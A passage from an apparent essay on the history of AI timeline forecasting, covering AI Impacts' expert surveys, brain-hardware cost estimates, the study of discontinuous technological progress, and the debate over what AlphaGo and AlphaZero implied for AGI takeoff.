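Finally, people can easily mistake a lower bound for a best guess. Karnofsky himself shortened "at least 10 percent" to "a '10% chance'" when he weighed the stakes in a companion post. That was harmless, because a higher probability would only have strengthened his case, but the mistake matters more when setting a budget. If a forecaster's best guess is 40 percent and a funder hears 10, the funder in the example above will spend $40 million when $190 million would be better. The funder may also conclude that there is a 90 percent chance of no transformative AI by 2036, which Karnofsky never claimed. Yudkowsky was still complaining about statements of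 this kind in 2025.

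## AI Impacts' surveys, hardware estimates and study of sudden jumps

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014 as a project housed at MIRI in Berkeley. They wanted to make the evidence on AI timelines public so that anyone could dispute it, whereas Karnofsky relied on private conversations.

Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, based the project on the premises that the details of AI's arrival matter, because people with seven years to prepare should act differently from people with seventy, and that existing data can improve guesses about those details a good deal. Researchers can't look up when AI will overtake humans, but they can look up what computing costs or count the signals in a brain, so Grace and Christiano started with small factual questions. They wrote a short page on each and planned to revise the pages as people found mistakes. In *AI Impacts*, the LessWrong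 post announcing the project, Grace warned that the site covered so little that it suited only "particularly risk-tolerant or topic-neutral" readers.

AI Impacts was a tiny operation. In 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute gave it $8,700 and the Future of Life Institute gave it $49,310, which together paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, *New funding for AI Impacts*, 2015). Open Philanthropy gave it $32,000 in December 2016 (*AI Impacts — General Support (2016)*, 2017) and, in 2018, another $100,000 over two years. The four grants total about $190,000.

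AI Impacts had more influence than one would expect from its budget. Muehlhauser wrote that the 2015 timelines study for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later used, relied heavily on Grace and Christiano's work. When Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts agreed, they were therefore sometimes relying on the same investigation.

### Earlier surveys and who had answered them

AI Impacts catalogued twelve earlier surveys on human-level AI. In seven of them, respondents gave a date by which they saw a 50 percent chance of it, and all seven medians fell between 2035 and 2050. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the seven are groups from Müller and Bostrom's survey that the catalogue counts separately. The other three were polls at two conferences and a series of 37 interviews, and a large share of the people in them worked on AGI or were enthusiastic or worried about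 it.

The milestones also differed. At the 2009 AGI conference, the milestone was passing the Turing test, which some people take to mean little more than holding a normal conversation. The interviewees, who gave the earliest median, 2035, were asked only about an AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

AGI researchers may give early dates because optimists join the field or because people in the field know the most about the problem. AI Impacts added that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

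AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did, both in Müller and Bostrom's survey and in MIRI's collection of individual predictions, which AI Impacts cleaned up and analysed. The collection has a further selection problem, because it includes only people who chose to make a prediction, and someone who doesn't expect human-level AI for a century has less reason to make one.

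But people closer to the field don't always predict earlier dates. In Toby Walsh's 2017 poll, the non-experts expected human-level AI to arrive 22 years earlier than the AI experts did. Finding out how much enthusiasm for AGI had affected the earlier surveys required surveying a large group of researchers who hadn't been selected for their interest in it.

### The 2016 survey

Grace did this in May and June 2016 with John Salvatier of AI Impacts and three others. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports that they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading meetings in machine learning, and received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 percent. They left the survey's topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views on AI timelines would be no more likely than others to open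 it. They also offered payment and kept the survey to about twelve minutes.

Grace and colleagues looked up 399 people who had not replied, to compare them with those who had. On average the non-respondents had more citations (4,528 against 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6). Their absence could have skewed the results if senior researchers expected different dates, but among respondents neither seniority nor citations predicted the date. The check can't detect differences that wouldn't be on a CV, such as how interesting someone finds the question.

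Grace and colleagues used HLMI in its strict sense, covering every task, but asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Respondents were also to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 10 percent chance of HLMI after 9 years, in 2025, and a 50 percent chance after 45 years, in 2061.

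Respondents' individual curves varied enormously, but they didn't seem to know it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that more than half guessed they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

The question closest to the one in earlier surveys produced a median of about 2057, at least seven years later than any of the seven earlier medians. This surprised Grace, since machine learning had advanced quickly in the meantime. She had also made the definition stricter, partly because she feared that earlier respondents had imagined a fairly low level of performance, and the stricter definition may explain some or all of the difference. So replacing AGI enthusiasts with ordinary machine learning researchers moved the date by a decade or two at most. Machine learning researchers may be optimists too, compared with people who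 chose other careers.

### The same question with different answers

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in more than one way because they suspected that the wording would affect the answers, and it had a larger effect than almost anything else they measured.

Some respondents answered questions about occupations instead of a direct question about HLMI. They estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then when they could replace workers in an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and finally when all occupations would be fully automatable. On average, they gave full automation a 50 percent chance within 122 years. That was 77 years later than the equivalent forecast for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

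Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents got "fixed probabilities" and gave the number of years until the event had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. The others got "fixed years" and gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. (The paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but AI Impacts' fuller account gives it as 20.) A person with a settled probability curve in mind would give consistent answers to both forms. The table shows median answers from AI Impacts' account.

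| Event | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| One of the last occupations | 100 | 0% |
| All occupations | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI, asked directly | 40 | 10% |

People consistently gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities than when asked for dates. For HLMI, people asked for dates put a 50 percent chance 40 years away, while people asked for the chance within 40 years said 30 percent. These answers are easy to compare because a typo made the second question ask about 40 years instead of 50.

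The effect was weakest for truck driving, the most familiar job. Respondents given fixed probabilities and those given fixed years both put the chance of automation within 10 years at 50 percent. For AI research, one half of respondents gave a 50 percent chance within 50 years and the other half gave 10 percent. Respondents seem to have had a fairly definite opinion about self-driving trucks, but to have made up an answer about the automation of research when asked.

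Grace and colleagues averaged the results from the two wordings because they found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which is more accurate. Respondents asked for the year of a 50 percent chance have to assume that there is such a year, which may pull their answers earlier, while those asked for the chance within 20 years can answer zero.

Choosing between asking about tasks and asking about occupations is no easier. Thinking about particular jobs might make people notice difficulties they skip over when they think about "every task". Or it might make them focus on the hardest job they can imagine, and remind them of trade unions and licensing boards even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

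The seven earlier medians all came from people who had been asked directly for dates, the kind of question that gave the earliest answers in 2016. The medians therefore agree partly because the questions were alike. The same is true of the match between the 2057 median and the 2061 median of Walsh's AI experts, which Grace and colleagues cited as a sign that their result was robust.

The survey also asked researchers a version of Robin Hanson's question about how far their own subfield had come. AI Impacts had not analysed the answers carefully, but at a glance, unlike Hanson's results, they did not imply timelines of centuries.

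### Where respondents had studied

The largest difference between groups of respondents was geographical. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put a 50 percent chance on HLMI arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. After controlling for seniority, citations, gender and the form of the question, the North Americans expected the wait to be nearly three times as long.

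Grace and colleagues reported the gap without explaining it, but their figures for individual jobs offer a clue. The two groups differed by only 0.4 years on truck drivers and about 10 years on surgeons and retail salespeople, but by 64 years on full automation. The groups apparently agreed about what machine learning could do soon and disagreed about the distant, abstract question, where the wording had also made the most difference.

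The headline figure of 45 years combines very different regional forecasts. It would have been lower if more of the authors at the two conferences had come from Asia, even if no researcher's forecast had changed.

### What a funder could take from the survey

The wording of the question could determine whether survey answers met a funder's threshold of 2 percent within 20 years. The median answer was 10 percent for the HLMI question but 0.01 percent for the question about all occupations.

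A median is the wrong summary for this purpose, though. If 51 people out of 100 give a probability of zero and 49 give 20 percent, the median is zero but the average is almost 10 percent. Someone who trusts all the respondents equally should use the average. Grace and colleagues' average curve for full automation, which combines both forms of the question, reached 10 percent after 20 years, in 2036. In the month the survey began, Karnofsky published the same lower bound of 10 percent and the same 2036 deadline for transformative AI, which is an easier target than full automation. On the direct question, the average reached 10 percent in 2025, 11 years sooner.

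The survey supports a chance of at least 10 percent by 2036 much better than it supports any median date. The support still isn't strong, because the early part of the curve depends on a minority of respondents who gave high probabilities to early dates, and they may have answered carelessly.

Respondents were also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

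Grace and colleagues knew that expertise might not help much. They cited a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. But they also noted that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar power has been remarkably regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs. They also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and respondents expected 20 of them within ten years, so the forecasts could eventually be checked. Wiblin and Harris (2018) report in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn’t a great guide* that Grace meanwhile treated expert guesses as only weak evidence.

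### The price of a brain

Some survey questions were about what drives AI progress. One group of respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20. Their median answer was 50 percent less. Other respondents gave the same median answer for a decade with half as much progress in algorithms. If hardware matters that much, it is useful to know when computers will match the brain's computing power.

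Grace (2015) estimated when a brain's worth of computing would cost $100 an hour, about what an expensive worker costs. Grace combined other people's estimates of the brain's computation with computing prices at the time. Capacity for one arithmetic operation per second (one FLOPS) cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour, and the price had been falling tenfold roughly every four years.

| Estimate | Brain's FLOPS | Cost per hour in 2015 | Falls to $100 an hour |
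|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, network of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical activity within neurons | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, chemistry of neurons | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The dates span almost half a century because nobody knows what counts as an operation in a brain, or how much of the detail matters. The choice of $100 an hour also affects them. Moravec thought a human-level machine would make economic sense only once its "brain" cost about $1,000 to buy, while Grace thought someone would build one at $1 million. A factor of 1,000 takes twelve years at that rate of progress, so they could read dates twelve years apart off the same graph.

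Grace and Christiano then tried a measure that avoids counting operations. Large computers often spend more of their effort on moving information around than on arithmetic, and the brain also devotes much of its material and energy to communication. A standard test of this ability has a computer search a huge random network of points joined by links, or "edges". Its score is the number of edges it follows each second, called traversed edges per second (TEPS). A brain can't take the test, but it is itself a network, and each signal crossing a synapse (a junction between neurons) is a bit like a computer following an edge. The calculation in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* goes as follows:

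1. The brain has 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses.
2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times a second. If synapses carry signals at the same rate, the brain performs at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS.
3. The best computer on the test, a supercomputer called Sequoia, managed about 23 trillion. The brain was therefore somewhere between roughly as powerful as Sequoia and thirty times as powerful.
4. Sequoia cost about $250 million. Spread over five years and with electricity added, this is about $6,100 an hour, or $0.26 an hour for every billion TEPS.
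5. At that price, matching the brain cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour in 2015.
6. If the price fell tenfold every four years, it would reach $100 an hour in 4 × log₁₀(47) to 4 × log₁₀(1,700) years, which is about 7 to 13, or between 2022 and 2028.

The range in TEPS spans a factor of only 36, compared with hundreds of billions for the estimates in FLOPS. But this narrower range depends on treating communication between neurons as the thing to measure, and a lot might also happen inside each neuron. The brain's network also has thousands of connections per neuron, while the test's network has an average of 32 per point. AI Impacts expected this difference to matter little.

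The price of hardware was easier to check. AI Impacts found prices for five supercomputers, mostly from second-hand sources, which worked out to between $0.09 and $4.75 an hour for a billion TEPS. Much of this spread arose because some machines had used only a small part of their capacity in the test, and correcting for that lowered the highest figure to $1.13. The same performance cost $0.26 an hour on an iPad 3, equal to the figure for the Sequoia supercomputer.

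The rate of decline turned out to be the weakest step. The TEPS test dated only from 2010, so AI Impacts had borrowed the four-year figure from the long-run price of FLOPS. Two years later, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cheapest hardware was getting ten times cheaper only every 10 to 16 years. With those rates and the same estimate of the brain, the calculation gives 17 to 52 years, so the brain's TEPS would cost $100 an hour sometime between 2032 and 2067.

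### Why matching the brain does not date AI

Later in 2017, AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* combined the TEPS work with the new prices. It gave a 30 percent chance that computing as powerful as a human brain was already available at a human's wage, a 45 percent chance that it would become available between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would take longer. AI Impacts was not confident in these figures, which came from a simple calculation whose dates ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future.

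How useful such a date is for predicting AI depends on software. At one extreme, if the brain runs on simple ideas, someone will build human-level AI soon after the hardware becomes affordable. At the other, if the brain relies on algorithms that nobody understands, no realistic amount of hardware will make up for not having them. Grace thought the truth was probably in between, so human-level AI would be more likely to arrive around the same time as brain-level hardware than at most other times, though that would not be its expected date.

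Hardware and software can substitute for each other, since an inefficient program might reach human level only on a machine much more powerful than a brain, while an efficient one might need far less computing power. A well-funded project also needn't wait until hardware costs as little as human wages. AI Impacts considered the case where hardware costs a thousand times as much as a person but does a thousand times as much useful work, which would be equally good value.

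A machine able to run a brain-like program today may also be far too weak to discover one by training. When Open Philanthropy later commissioned its own study of the brain's computation, it wanted the result mainly to help estimate when researchers could afford to *train* various AI systems. Coefficient Giving's *New report on how much computational power it takes* distinguishes this use from how Moravec and Kurzweil used such numbers.

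If powerful enough hardware already exists and human-level AI doesn't, then hardware was not the only thing missing, which is a problem for forecasts based on hardware alone. Suppose that in 2017 someone gave a 20 percent chance to the theory that human-level AI appears as soon as the hardware does, and accepted AI Impacts' estimate of a 30 percent chance that the hardware already existed. If the theory were true, there would be a 70 percent chance that human-level AI did not exist yet. Its absence should therefore have lowered their probability for the theory from 20 percent to (0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80), or about 15 percent.

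This is a small change because AI Impacts was so unsure whether the hardware existed. If it had been certain that the hardware existed, it would have had to reject the theory. Someone who learns that brain-level hardware is five years away should expect AI sooner, but someone who learns that it arrived ten years ago should think that software is the harder part, and perhaps expect AI later. AI Impacts thought that, on balance, its hardware estimates were still a reason to expect human-level AI sooner than one would without them.

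### Measuring a jump in years

Surveys and price trends are most useful if AI improves gradually, but some people thought it might not. Algorithms don't need factories, so a lucky idea could in principle improve a program very quickly. In February 2015 AI Impacts began collecting cases of other technologies that had improved suddenly, a project described in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015).

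Grace measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that explosives could be compared with superconductors. Suppose a record rises steadily from 100 to 200 over fifty years, at 2 a year, and the next year someone reaches 400. The trend predicted 202, so the new record is 198 too high, which is 99 years of progress at 2 a year.

The size of the jump depends on the trend one assumes. If the same record had been growing exponentially, it had doubled in fifty years, and the leap from 200 to 400 was one more doubling. That doubling should have taken fifty years but took one, so the jump was 49 years. AI Impacts found the same dependence in real data on land speed records. Compared with a single straight line through all the records, there was no jump of more than ten years. When the researchers divided the history into several straight lines, they found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and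 13 years.

Nuclear weapons were the most extreme sudden jump that Grace described in *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute. In the 1,100 years before 1945, the explosive power of a given weight of explosive doubled less than twice. The first nuclear weapons increased it by more than eleven doublings. At one doubling every 550 years, that is about 6,000 years of progress. Grace called this estimate conservative, and it is, because a straight-line trend would put the figure at around three million years.

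At that point, nuclear weapons were the only jump Grace had found that equaled substantially more than a century of progress at the previous rate. High-temperature superconductors came close. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose from 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in the 1980s, then reached 130 within seven years of physicists discovering a new class of ceramics in 1986. Most of the other technologies showed no jump, or one of about 10 to 30 years. Grace concluded that big jumps were fairly rare and "should not be the default expectation".

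The final results were less reassuring. By April 2020 the researchers had examined 37 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reported ten events that abruptly and clearly added more than a century of progress to some measure, five that added between ten and a hundred years, and 48 that were smaller or less clear-cut. Other trends had gone smoothly, including the energy of particle accelerators, where AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years.

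Ten events in 37 trends is about one for every four trends. The rate for ordinary technologies is probably lower, though the study doesn't show by how much. The researchers started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. Many came from friends and from questions on Facebook and Quora, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. People asked for examples of sudden progress will name the most dramatic ones they know, which may be why the study found twice as many clear jumps of over a century as clear jumps of ten to a hundred years.

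Because the results came out in 2020, people making decisions between 2015 and 2019 had only the interim finding that big jumps were rare. During those years, many in AI safety became less confident that AI's final rise would be abrupt, a change discussed in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*. Grace's interim results and Christiano's arguments for gradual progress both fitted that change, so it is hard to say how much the case studies contributed.

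### Would there be warning?

A jump removes all warning of human-level AI only if it is at least as long as the time left. Suppose some measure of AI ability is rising steadily and will reach human level in 45 years. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress would shorten that to 35 years, which still leaves plenty of time. Only a jump of 45 years or more would take AI to human level at once, and the history suggests that such jumps are uncommon in any given decade. But when the trend is eight years from human level, a ten-year jump is enough to reach it. The reassurance from Grace's work should therefore have weakened as AI got closer to human level.

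The number of years in a jump also depends on how slow the earlier progress was. Explosives had barely improved for a thousand years, so any large gain would have counted as centuries of progress. In a field that is already improving quickly, the same gain can count as only a few years. Such a field may therefore change a lot in a single year even if it has never had a century-long jump.

Experts can sometimes see a big jump coming. Physicists began to consider nuclear energy in 1939, and the United States tested a weapon in 1945. People following the physics had about six years' notice of a jump equal to six thousand years of progress, and everybody else had almost none. Grace hoped researchers would get similar warning of AI, since they can watch its inputs. If hardware prices start to fall more slowly, for example, they should expect AI later.

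Smooth progress doesn't guarantee much warning either. An ability that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold in two years without any jump in the trend. Respondents to the 2016 survey thought a rapid change after HLMI was possible but unlikely. They gave a median probability of 10 percent that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 50 percent within thirty. They gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within those two years.

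The wording may have affected even these answers. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about an argument that AI doing its own research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half gave the argument roughly an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

Anyone with a record of past performance can apply Grace's measure to AI. In 2016 the obvious case to test was Go, where AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol less than two months before the survey began.

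## AlphaGo and AlphaZero as evidence

Go was hard for computers because it has far more legal moves per turn than chess and nobody could write good rules for judging who was ahead. When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the best programs played like strong amateurs. Bostrom wrote that they had been improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year, and that if this continued "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade". This hedged extrapolation points to about 2024.

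Other experts gave very different dates. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted a superhuman program in four years. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, thought it would take about another decade. A computer scientist writing in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* had expected it to take until at least 2030.

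DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. This was a year later than Yamashita had expected, eight years earlier than Bostrom had expected, and at least fourteen years earlier than the last forecast, so how surprising the win was depends a lot on which forecast one uses.

### How the programs learned

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, at its London headquarters in October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games but lost two of five faster informal ones. DeepMind announced the result the following January, ten hours after Facebook had publicised its own Go program, according to The Guardian's *No Go*. An improved AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol by four games to one.

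That AlphaGo learned in stages:

1. A neural network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, using 160,000 games from an online server.
2. The network then played more than a million games against versions of itself, and DeepMind's training procedure made the moves of the winning side more likely.
3. A second network learned from self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.
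4. During a game, a search program looked ahead. The first network suggested moves worth exploring, and the second judged the positions they led to, together with quick random playouts to the end of the game.

This eliminated hand-written rules for judging a position, though the search still used some hand-picked features of Go.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games, hand-picked features or random playouts. It had one network instead of two and began by playing at random. At each move, a search guided by the network found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, which made the next round of searches stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none, according to the World Economic Forum's *This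 Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017).

AlphaZero followed in December 2017. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing the rest.

All of these programs used the rules of the game. Each could compute the exact position a move would produce, determine the winner of every game, and play millions of practice games at no risk.

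People drew three conclusions from AlphaGo and AlphaZero: that human-level AI was closer than they had thought, that AI progress comes in jumps, and that simple general methods beat accumulated human knowledge. These conclusions don't depend on each other. Someone could believe that general methods will win but expect them to improve smoothly, or accept that progress in Go jumped but think this has no bearing on AGI.

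### Did it bring AGI closer?

On the day of the January 2016 announcement, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained, and that AlphaGo was one. He did not count robotic cars or Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He didn't think deep learning would necessarily lead to AGI by itself. But chess-style search fails at Go, he argued, and human masters play it largely by intuition. If neural networks could learn that intuition, and a single design could also learn dozens of Atari games, then human intelligence was perhaps not very complicated, and researchers were starting to find algorithms that generalise as the human cortex does.

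A commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo*, a LessWrong thread about the announcement, replied that this "proves too much". When programs mastered chess, someone could have said that searching through many possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and only engineering remained. Chess players and Go players use the same cortex, after all. People can also learn from one example or in a changing world, which no neural network of the time could do without a lot of task-specific engineering.

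Another commenter answered that the brain uses the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking, so a method that had succeeded at vision and then Go might soon succeed at the rest. The sceptic replied that a laptop, too, uses the same circuitry for spreadsheets and video games.

I think the comparison with chess is a good objection to treating success at any one game as a sign of AGI, but Yudkowsky had a reason to treat chess and Go differently.

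Deep Blue's methods had been of little use outside chess, while neural networks had already worked on images, speech and Atari games. Someone who had followed those earlier results already had most of the evidence that deep learning was widely applicable, which limits how much AlphaGo added.

Most other reactions were more cautious. A researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2016) called AlphaGo a more significant advance in method than Deep Blue. Irpan (2016), in notes written during the match with Lee, called the first win historic but warned against expecting AGI within a few years because of it. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that DeepMind had shown a general way to build narrow systems, but that building general systems would require, among other things, using what a system had learned on one task to do another.

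### Was it a jump?

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), written during the match with Lee, Yudkowsky used AlphaGo to argue that AI can improve very suddenly. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, had compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that in Go, it had taken only five months to get from one person landing on Mars to overpopulation. He also thought AI would spend very little time near human level, and wrote that the period when AI was about as good as the best human Go players "was a week in late January".

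AlphaGo then played some strange, poor moves and lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this partly invalidated the piece, and that people might continue to sometimes beat a flawed but mostly superhuman machine for longer than he had thought.

The claim about human level also depends on which humans are being compared. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 and the best player only in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie. By that estimate, programs took more than thirty years to cross the whole human range, although AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui to beating Ke Jie in nineteen months.

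Brundage made the most careful attempt to measure the surprise, shortly after the January announcement. He argued that a fair comparison with earlier programs has to allow for hardware, data and effort:

- The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had reportedly used.
- Hardware alone moved AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Elo ratings predict results from the difference between two players' scores, and a difference of 800 points means that the stronger player should score about 99 percent.
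- DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project. Facebook had one or two, and their program had still gained two or three dan in a few months by using neural networks.

Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the simple trend, but that it wasn't obvious whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for investment and hardware. Karnofsky agreed that, given these factors, it was "debatable" whether the result should have surprised anyone.

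This is a good answer to the claim that DeepMind had found a far better algorithm. It is a weaker argument against sudden jumps in general, because a company that suddenly spends a lot on a neglected problem still produces a sudden result. Brundage noted that if DeepMind had taken on the project ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithms and better hardware, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in a single step.

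AlphaGo Zero also needed a lot of hardware. It could play on a single machine with four of Google's specialised chips, but AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* put the cost of the computing behind it at roughly $10 million. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the computing used in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year, and 300,000-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. AI Impacts estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, one experiment would cost $10 billion by 2021 or 2022, so spending couldn't keep driving progress at that rate for long.

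For chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's Elo rating never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1984 and 2018. The largest notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress. This fits *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which found that algorithms tend to improve in small steps that look fairly smooth over several years.

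AlphaZero doesn't seem to have been a big jump in chess either. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) rated it at about 3,500 and Stockfish at about 3,400, with chess programs gaining about 50 points a year, which put AlphaZero two years ahead. But CITP also cited an estimate that even perfect play would be rated only about 3,600. A program starting from Stockfish's level could therefore gain at most about 200 points, or four years of progress. Since no chess program could have made a ten-year jump by this measure, we can infer very little about AlphaZero from the lack of one.

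Playing several games with one method might be a better measure. AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that it had heard this claim but not investigated it. It doubted that anyone had been trying hard to improve on that measure before, and thought that one jump among many areas of AI research wouldn't make others much more likely.

### Christiano's explanation

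In early 2018 Christiano argued that change would be gradual, because before anyone built an AI able to transform the economy, someone would build a slightly worse one that already had large effects. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

AlphaGo looks like a counterexample, but a commenter in a discussion of Yudkowsky's views relayed Christiano's explanation that few people were working on computer Go and there was little money in it, so a big company could make several years of easy improvements at once. Where many firms are competing for large profits, they will already have made the easy improvements.

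The evidence from Go and chess fits this view quite well, since chess programs had been competing for decades. On this view, the relevant question about AGI is how crowded the field will be just before someone builds it.

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, by Rice, quotes a reply from Yudkowsky's side, which argues that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. On this view, a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights needn't have 95 percent of the ability, so researchers could watch AI techniques accumulate smoothly and still be surprised by what the next system can do. Rice also asks whether there was a jump inside DeepMind. If DeepMind's own versions improved steadily, outsiders saw a jump mainly because the company published rarely.

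### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a takeoff so fast and local that one AI project outgrows the rest of the world. In October 2017, Yudkowsky claimed in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side, and Hanson replied within days.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed first about human knowledge. As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson thought rapid gains across many areas were unlikely because so much ability depends on slowly accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero did without centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Yudkowsky recalled saying that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and thought events had confirmed this.

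Yudkowsky accepted the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all the experience it needs, but he noted that people still took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He thought Hanson's position now depended on assuming that the real world contains vital facts that even a very fast AI can't learn quickly. That assumption is more plausible for medicine, where an AI can't run a million clinical trials in three days, than for mathematics, where it can check a very large number of proofs.

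Another question was how many parts a general AI needs. Hanson had expected AI companies to depend on components from many other firms, but AlphaGo Zero was too simple to fit that expectation. He answered that computer science has long had simple tools with superhuman abilities, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, since most useful software combines simple tools in very complicated ways. He had made a similar argument about the brain to Open Philanthropy (2016), saying he thought it has many different modules, so improving any one does little for the whole.

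Yudkowsky also pointed to DeepMind's lead as evidence that one laboratory can get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson had already responded to this argument after the match with Lee. He said that single products, such as a Go program, often improve in big steps. An AGI would need a range of abilities more like a whole nation's, and nations grow steadily because their growth is the sum of many small innovations. If an economy has 100 equally important tasks and AI suddenly advances by ten years at one of them, the average advances by about five weeks. But averaging smooths progress only if the jumps happen separately. A method that advances fifty tasks by ten years at once moves the average by five years.

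In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo, because events were more extreme than even he had expected. Hanson said that fast progress in narrow areas was nothing new, and he thought that progress averaged over all areas had been slow.

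Hanson was right that one board game is little evidence of the breadth of abilities an economy needs. But he went too far in treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. The program kept getting stronger as DeepMind removed parts of it, which should at least a little surprise someone who thinks ability comes from complicated combinations of tools. Two months later, AlphaZero strengthened the point by learning three games with one method, though all three were two-player games with fixed rules and nothing hidden from either player.

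Hanson had already said his view would shift if he saw a dataset of software projects in which some kind of AI showed unusually large and general gains, but neither side produced one.

### How far to move a forecast

Suppose that before AlphaGo someone gave AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and then a program mastered Go a decade earlier than expected. Moving the whole forecast ten years earlier would be a mistake, because it assumes that the same obstacles hold back progress on Go and AGI.

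The update should depend on how much likelier the early win was if AGI was near than if it was far. Say that Go is representative if it draws on the abilities that AGI most needs. In that case, suppose the early win had a 60 percent chance if AGI was near and 10 percent if it was far. If Go isn't representative, suppose the chance was 20 percent either way. For someone who thinks there is a one in four chance that Go is representative, the early win had these probabilities:

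- if AGI is near, 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%
- if AGI is far, 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

The new probability that AGI is near is (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.175), or about 16 percent. The table gives the result for other views of Go.

| Chance that Go is representative | New chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|
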